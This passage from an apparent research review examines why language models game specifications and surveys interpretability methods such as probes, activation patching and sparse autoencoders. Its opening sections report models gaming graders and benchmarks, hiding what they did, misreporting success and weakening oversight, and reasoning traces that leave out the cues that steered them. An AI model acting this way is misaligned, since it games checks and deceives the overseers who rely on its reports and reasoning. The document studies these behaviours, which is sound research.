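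In coding tests about matters of style, the grader's influence also tended to grow during training, while the influence of users relative to developers changed little. On the early version, both sets of documents had the side effect of making promise-breaking much rarer, probably because they drew attention to honesty. Comparing the two copies largely removes this effect, since both received documents on the same subject. These saved versions of o3 had no safety training, so the size of the gap may differ in models that people use.

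The researchers put the preferences in training documents because a model might treat a preference stated in the prompt as a test. In one example they give, GPT-5.5 did this and submitted code in the user's preferred style instead of the grader's. Experiments that vary only the wording of a prompt can't rule out that possibility. GPT-5's drop to 1% could mean that it now understood the request, had an alternative to gaming, or expected a grader to penalize gaming.

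The same problem makes small drops in gaming more informative than large ones. An instruction against cheating should have discouraged o3 from gaming METR's task both by clarifying the intent and by suggesting a penalty, but it had no noticeable effect. One possible reason is that o3 could read the scoring program in tasks like this one, and the instruction didn't change what that program rewarded.

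The February test is relevant to a model that pursues the grader's approval, because the test determines its score. Such a model may judge accurately which features matter to its goal. The problem is the goal itself, so teaching the model to recognize irrelevant information would not help.

### How much each cause explains

No study has taken a representative sample of specification gaming and sorted it by cause, so nobody knows what share each cause accounts for. The overall rate is also unclear. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports attempts to get around restrictions, or to access services illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and says these attempts were aimed at finishing the user's task. Rogero cites a study by the research group Transluce, which found severe cases of misreporting success or weakening oversight in nearly 2% of real coding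 sessions. The two figures can't be compared directly because they count different behaviour and a session contains many completions.

Much of the tendency to game specifications probably comes from faulty rewards, at least in coding. Further reinforcement learning increased gaming in all four pairs of models, and training on exploitable tasks led a model to game tasks through attacks it had not used before. In the goblin case, a faulty reward alone explains the behaviour.

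Misunderstanding explains the airline booking well and may explain many of the disputed security cases, but it can explain only a small part of o3's conduct on METR's task. The best explanation for that conduct, and for cases where a model hid what it had done, is that the model knowingly departed from the intended task. The promise-breaking experiment shows that reinforcement learning can make such departures more likely.

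Many cases fall between these, and the evidence doesn't show which kind they are. They include nearly all of GPT-5's gaming on single functions, an unknown part of the gaming on larger projects, and some cases that may not be gaming. Rogero reports that the software company Cursor examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding benchmark and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution. That defeats the purpose of a benchmark, but a programmer with a real bug would be sensible to look for a published fix. Unless the instructions ruled this out, the model may have done what most users would want.

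An experiment could divide the group by separately varying whether the request states its purpose and whether the model has learned from training documents that the grader checks only the tests. If stating the purpose led the model to leave the extra line out of the calendar function even when it expected to lose a point for doing so, misunderstanding would be the natural explanation. If the model left the line out only when it expected a grader to penalize the line, it had probably understood what the company wanted from the start.

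## Finding out what a model treats as relevant

To find out whether a model treats the price of the chairs as relevant, a researcher can change the price and see whether the answer changes, ask the model, or examine its activations. Changing the price directly measures how much the answer depends on it, and works even on models whose parameters are secret. But this method tests only the features someone thought to change, and it doesn't explain the result. For example, pages of made-up words changed models' answers, but probably not because the models treated the words as evidence. It is also hard to judge a change in the answer without a standard for how large it should have been. Wu and Xiao's audit of proxies added such a standard.

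Asking a model which features it treats as relevant is easy and can bring up features that nobody thought to test, but the features it names may not be the ones it uses. Researchers can also examine a model's activations to find out what information it has available, and alter them to test whether its answer depends on that information. This requires access to the model's parameters.

### Asking about single words

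In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) compared the first two methods on four open-weight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. The models wrote out their reasoning on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. The researchers then deleted one earlier word of the reasoning at a time and checked whether the most likely next word changed. If it did, they called the deleted word a pivot word. In one example, the model gave "complete" a probability of 14.4% and "significant" 12.1%. Deleting an earlier "and" lowered "complete" to 8.5% and made "significant" the most likely next word.

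The researchers then marked each pivot word in the text and asked the same model whether deleting it would change the next word. The correct answer was always yes. Depending on the model and the test, the answer was no for 10.7% to 46.4% of the pivot words with the two Gemma models, and for 31.3% to 79.7% with the two Qwen models. Larger models weren't reliably more accurate.

These rates don't show whether the models can tell pivot words from other words, since a model that answered yes every time would have scored perfectly. The question is also hard because two candidates for the next word can be almost equally likely, and because deleting "and" can leave an ungrammatical sentence whose continuation changes for reasons unrelated to the problem.

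The wrong answers were often sensible, though. People who reviewed 150 pivot words that one model had dismissed agreed that 87% were superfluous to the reasoning. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 also largely agreed with the models' verdicts, although neither had access to the models' activations. So the models were probably judging from the text, as any reader would, whether a word should matter instead of reporting whether it did.

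The model's judgment of which words matter is still useful. Jiang and colleagues ranked the words of each prompt by how much deleting them changed the probability of the whole response. They then blocked the most influential word that the model had judged unimportant and had it answer again. This raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on GSM8K from 72.3% to 81.2%. Blocking the most influential word regardless of that judgment lowered accuracy to 44.2%, probably because the word was often a number the problem needed.

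The average gain over five tests was only 1.1 to 3.9 points, depending on the model. In repeated runs with random sampling, the GSM8K gain for Qwen3.5-4B was 5.5 points rather than 8.9. The request for a verdict also included a statement that common function words are almost always filler, which may account for some of the gain.

### What models keep in a summary

A word limit on a summary forces a model to choose what to keep. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) used such limits to study 13 models, the newest of which was GPT-4o. The models summarized medical trials, parts of research papers and meeting transcripts in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. The researchers wrote a list of questions for each kind of document and measured how fully each summary answered them. They call the result salience, but it describes what a model writes, which may differ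 from how strongly a piece of information affects the model's internal processing.

Even 10-word summaries of medical trials usually named the study's focus and the condition treated. The study's design and the statistical significance of its results mostly appeared only at 100 words or more. The summaries regularly included adverse effects, though only 26% of the abstracts mentioned them, so the models weren't just keeping whatever is common in such documents.

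The researchers then asked the models to rate the importance of each question from 1 to 5. On average, these ratings had a correlation of only 0.33 with what the same models put in their summaries. This is partly because the ratings were unstable, with an average correlation of 0.45 between repeated sets from the same model. But GPT-4o's ratings were fairly stable, at 0.76, and still had a correlation of only 0.50 with its summaries. In one example, three physicians all gave the statistical results of a trial a 5 and the models gave them a 4.0, but the models' summaries treated those results more like a 2.5.

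Agreement with people was weak too. Eighteen specialists rated the same questions, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.24 with the models' summaries, compared with 0.22 for a program that chose text at random. The models' own ratings matched the specialists' slightly better, at 0.32. However, the specialists' ratings are an uncertain standard, because they rated questions without writing any summaries and their correlation with each other ranged from 0.60 for meetings to 0.16 for astrophysics papers.

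### Cues that reasoning traces leave out

A reasoning trace might be a better guide than a rating, because the model writes it while working on the task. Researchers usually test this by adding a hint. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) lists several hints, including a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C and code that seems to belong to the grading program.

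The score depends on which answers the researchers count. *CRoS* (2026) starts with questions the model gets right on its own, then adds a hint towards a wrong answer. The score is

switched answers whose trace acknowledges the hint's influence / all answers that switched to the hinted one.

If a hint changes 40 answers out of 100 and 10 of those 40 traces include an acknowledgment that the model used the hint, the score is 25%. Dividing by all 100 questions would give 10%, but that figure would also depend on how often the model follows hints.

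Researchers also disagree about what counts as acknowledgment. In the study that lists the hints, any reference to a professor is enough, while *CRoS* counts only a statement that the hint influenced the answer. If a model mentions the professor, writes that it will check independently and then answers C, its trace would pass the first test but probably fail the second.

Yanda Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) suggests that the rate depends on how the model receives the cue. It tested 15 models with cues that favoured one of two options. In their traces, all 15 committed to following a preference less often when the cue only implied it than when the cue stated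 it. They also did so less often when the cue came from a tool than from the user. Traces may therefore be least informative for agents, which get much of their input from tools and most need monitoring.

Tests that use hints may make reasoning traces look less faithful than they are on harder tasks. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that traces tend to be faithful when a model needs the reasoning to succeed. A hint that supplies the answer removes that need. But stronger models need written reasoning less. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's traces are harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol.

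Training could also reward misleading traces. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) found that a trace written to justify a leaked answer often reads more fluently than honest reasoning, and that leading reward models tend to score it higher. A trace that names a feature as the reason for an answer is some evidence that the model used that feature, but the lack of any mention is much weaker evidence that the model ignored it.

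### Reading a prior from probabilities

A model's expectations also show in the probabilities it gives to possible next words, which researchers can read without asking for an explanation. Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Know but Don't Say*, give a model unfinished sentences such as "The impact of education on income is" and compare the probabilities of two continuations:

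score = log(P("positive") / P("negative")).

If "positive" has a probability of 0.30 and "negative" 0.10, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. The researchers repeat this with ten wordings. They use the average score as the feature's expected weight in a regression, and the spread of the scores as the uncertainty about that weight. The regression then updates these priors using the data.

They tested the method on 15 datasets after making the training data unrepresentative, for instance by leaving out certain groups. The rival method, AutoElicit, asks a language model to write down its priors in the role of various experts. Priors from probabilities did better on 11 of the 15. On a dataset used to predict whether people have high incomes, the chance of ranking a random person with a high income above a random person without one was 0.514 with the written priors and 0.745 with those from probabilities.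 Training on representative data gave 0.809. The researchers think models state their priors with too much confidence when asked to write them down.

On average, the method recovered 42% of the predictive performance lost to unrepresentative data. This average assigns zero to two datasets where the method made predictions worse, and counting them as losses lowers it to about 34%. On data from a power plant, a neutral prior centred on zero reduced the squared error from 515 to 24, while the language model's prior reduced it only to 510. The results also depended on the number of wordings. Using 15 instead of 10 lowered the score for predicting strokes from 0.69 to 0.39.

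The word "positive" is ambiguous. High blood pressure raises the risk of a stroke, so its weight should be positive, but most writers would call its impact negative. A score near zero is ambiguous too, because the model may expect the feature not to matter or may not know whether it raises or lowers the outcome. The score also measures only what the model would write about a feature. To find out whether the model relies on that feature in a task, researchers have to change the feature in the task and see whether the output changes.

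### Probing for relevance

Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, used probes to read a document's relevance to a search query from models' activations, in four steps:

1. Give the model a query, a document and a request to judge whether the document is relevant.
2. Save the list of numbers, h, at the last position of the prompt in one layer, just before the model answers.
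3. Using many pairs that people have labelled, find the weights w and constant b that best predict the labels from P(relevant) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))).
4. Test the probe on queries that played no part in the fitting, then repeat for every layer.

Across six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, probes did poorly in the early layers and best in the middle-to-late ones. The table gives kappa values for agreement with people, both for the best probe, which the researchers chose on separate data, and for the models' written judgments.

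| Model | Any relevance: probe | Any relevance: written | Clear relevance: probe | Clear relevance: written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

The last three models' activations contained information about relevance that their written judgments did not. Some of this difference may come from different thresholds for calling a document relevant. Aya gave the highest grade to 37.0% of the documents it rated, while people gave it to 5.7%. The probe learned from people's labels how common relevant documents are, but the model didn't have those labels. The differences for the Qwen models are small for a test with only 54 queries.

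The researchers also fitted probes in one of seven languages, including Arabic, Japanese and Swahili, and tested them in the others. These probes did worse than probes tested in the language they were fitted in, but they still picked up some of the signal, again mostly in the later half of the layers. Part of that signal therefore doesn't depend on the words of a particular language.

### Patching activations

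To find out which parts of a model affect its judgment, and not just what a probe can read from them, Liu, Mao and Wen (2025), in *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?*, used activation patching:

1. Run the model with a query and a relevant document, and save its activations. The model should answer "yes".
2. Run it with the same query and an irrelevant document, so that it should answer "no".
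3. Repeat the second run, but replace one component's output with the saved one from the first.
4. Measure how far the answer moves back towards "yes".

For each run, let D be the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". The effect of the component is

(D patched − D irrelevant) / (D relevant − D irrelevant).

If D is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one and 1 after patching, the effect is 3 / 6 = 0.5, so this component restores half of the difference.

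In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest effects appeared first at the document and query in the early layers, then at the instruction in the middle layers, and finally at the last position, where the model answers. The pattern was similar when the model was asked which of two documents was more relevant, and in two other models.

The early effects are weaker evidence than they seem. The two documents differ in almost every word, so restoring what the first layer computes at the document's position is nearly the same as giving the model the other document. That would have a large effect whether or not the first layer has anything to do with relevance.

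The researchers also disabled 80 important attention heads by replacing their outputs with their averages. The model's F1 score, which combines how many relevant documents it finds with how many of its "yes" answers are right, fell from 0.91 to 0.47, about the level of guessing. Disabling 80 random heads left the score unchanged. Disabling only the 20 heads that mattered most at the last position lowered it to 0.55, while disabling the 20 that mattered most at the document lowered it only to 0.90. One of the last-position heads directly promotes the word "yes", so disabling heads like it might impair the model's answers to any yes-or-no question. Asking the model an unrelated yes-or-no question with the same heads disabled would show how much of the drop is specific to relevance.

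Both studies concern a document's relevance to a query, which is much narrower than relevance to a goal. When a company's test contradicts the calendar, the test is about the right subject, but whether it should determine the code depends on what the company wants, which matching a query to a document doesn't show. The models in these studies were also explicitly asked to judge relevance. The parts that produce such a judgment may not control what a model uses in other tasks, since the models in MisleadQA sometimes judged a passage inapplicable and chose its answer anyway. Some heads, such as the intrusion heads, pass on irrelevant text regardless of what the rest of the model does.

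### Sparse autoencoders and removing features

Probes find only the properties that a researcher decides to look for. A sparse autoencoder can suggest others. It is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, from which it can approximately rebuild the originals. Training minimizes

reconstruction error + λ × a penalty on active entries,

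where λ sets how strongly the training favours short descriptions. Researchers call each entry a feature, but it is a quantity inside the model and not a property of the task's input, so "unit" is clearer here. Ideally, each unit responds to one recognizable thing, such as legal language or the names of cities.

*PULSE* (Hao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) identifies units whose activity predicts which worked examples will help a model. The researchers tried 32 sets of examples with each of 64 questions and looked for units that were more active with the more helpful sets. They then used these units to pick sets for new questions. With this method and one example per prompt, Gemma 2 2B averaged 65.2% on four classification tasks, compared with 58.2% when they picked the example whose units were most similar overall to the question's, and 50.2% with random examples. With eight examples, the figures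 were 75.6%, 73.7% and 71.3%. These results don't show that the units cause the examples to help.

Removing a unit tests whether it causes a behavior, and can also correct the model. In 2024, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. Gender and profession were therefore confounded in the training data, a problem the CoinRun levels also had. The researchers examined the units that affected the classifier's decisions and switched off those that seemed to be about gender. On biographies balanced for gender, the accuracy of a classifier built on a small language model rose from roughly 60% to almost 90%, without new training data.

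Researchers can also remove a concept during training. In 2025, Helena Casademunt and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code while blocking directions in the activations that they had linked to misaligned answers. These models gave about a tenth as many misaligned answers to unrelated questions as models fine-tuned without the blocking, and learned the coding task about as well. In both experiments, someone had to recognize the unwanted concept. That was easy with gender but would be much harder with a proxy nobody had thought of.

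People usually identify a unit by its label, which another language model writes based on the texts that activate the unit most. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested whether such labels hold for the same content in other forms. The study used units of Gemma-3-27B that responded to both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described a subject. It checked whether these units also responded to the sentence in Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets.

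In a late layer, the units missed 7.3% of English paraphrases and 30.1% of the Serbian versions. For example, a unit labelled "Olympic athletes" didn't respond to a Serbian Cyrillic sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier. Choosing units that already worked in English and Russian makes the gap look larger than it would for an average unit, but it can't explain why the units missed 25.6% of Serbian sentences in Latin letters and 34.6% of the same sentences in Cyrillic.

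A different unit may have responded to the skier, so the model itself may not have missed the subject. This also complicates removal, because switching off a unit labelled "gender" may leave other units that carry the same information in rarer forms, and a test in English wouldn't reveal them.

Research groups have become more cautious about such methods. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering of models towards problems where it could measure progress. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, towards safety work that could be useful within 6 to 18 months. Researchers have found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but tools that translate activations into text have worked well enough for Anthropic to build monitors on them. Anthropic's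 team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### A proposed test for the option-A models

The following test is a proposal, and its numbers are invented. It concerns Mishra and colleagues' models, which often worked out the right answer after the always-A training and then chose A. Two explanations fit these answers equally well. A model may treat an option's place in the list as evidence that the option is correct, which would be misjudged relevance, or it may still register the right option as correct and choose A out of habit.

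In the juice-box problem, the right answer was $2, option D. Suppose option A is $20. The first step is to fit a probe that reads, just before the model answers, which option the model represents as correct. The copy trained on shuffled options is well suited to this because its choices mostly follow its calculations. But a probe fitted on ordinary questions might only read the letter the copy is about to write, so half of the fitting prompts should ask for the letter after the correct one, with A following D. A second probe should read which option is listed first. Some prompts should list the options as D, C, B, A, so that the first option isn't always labelled A.

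In the second step, the researcher applies both probes to the always-A copy and intervenes on what they read. To change the computed answer, the researcher patches in activations from a twin problem where the difference is $3, which is option B. To change the position, the researcher removes the direction that the second probe reads, in a layer before the model selects an option.

The third step is to predict what these interventions do on new problems with shuffled options. A simple model gives each option the score

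a × (1 if it matches the computed answer, otherwise 0) + b × (1 if it comes first, otherwise 0),

and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. With a = 2 and b = 5, the always-A copy would choose A 94% of the time and D only 5% of the time when the right answer is at D. Removing the position signal should reduce b to zero, which would raise the share of D to 71%. If the answers hardly change, the probe has found a signal that the copy doesn't use, and the intervention can't decide between the explanations. The same interventions on the shuffled copy, and random changes of the same size, would show whether any disturbance has this effect.

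A rise to 71% would confirm that the position signal matters, but both explanations allow that. These outcomes would separate them:

| Measurement | Position counts as evidence | Choosing A is a habit |
|---|---|---|
| Option registered as correct when $2 is at D | Often A | D |
| Effect of removing the position signal | Both the registered option and the answer move to D | Only the answer moves to D |
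| A follow-up question that uses the amount, such as the difference for three boxes | $60 | $6 |
| Copies saved during training | The registered option shifts along with the answers | The answers shift alone |

The follow-up question could come first, since it needs no access to activations. The saved copies are useful because Mishra and colleagues found that the original models did not prefer A. The preference emerged during the reward training, at times and to degrees that varied between models. Qwen2.5-3B is a natural first choice because its reasoning often stayed correct when its answer was wrong.

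A second way of reading the activations would guard against a misleading probe. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present preliminary work on the J++ lens, which translates activity in the middle layers into words and doesn't have to be fitted to the juice-box questions. If the lens showed the right option in the middle layers and A only near the end, that would favour the explanation that the model picks A out of habit.

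If the copy registers D as correct throughout and answers $6, that would be strong evidence against misjudged relevance in this case, but it wouldn't prove that the copy chooses A only out of habit. The copy could also register D as correct but choose A because it predicts that graders will reward A, much as the late version of o3 followed the grader described to it. To check, researchers could train the copy on documents describing a grader that rewards only correct answers. The copy should then switch to D if it was choosing A for the expected reward, and keep choosing A if the choice is only a habit.
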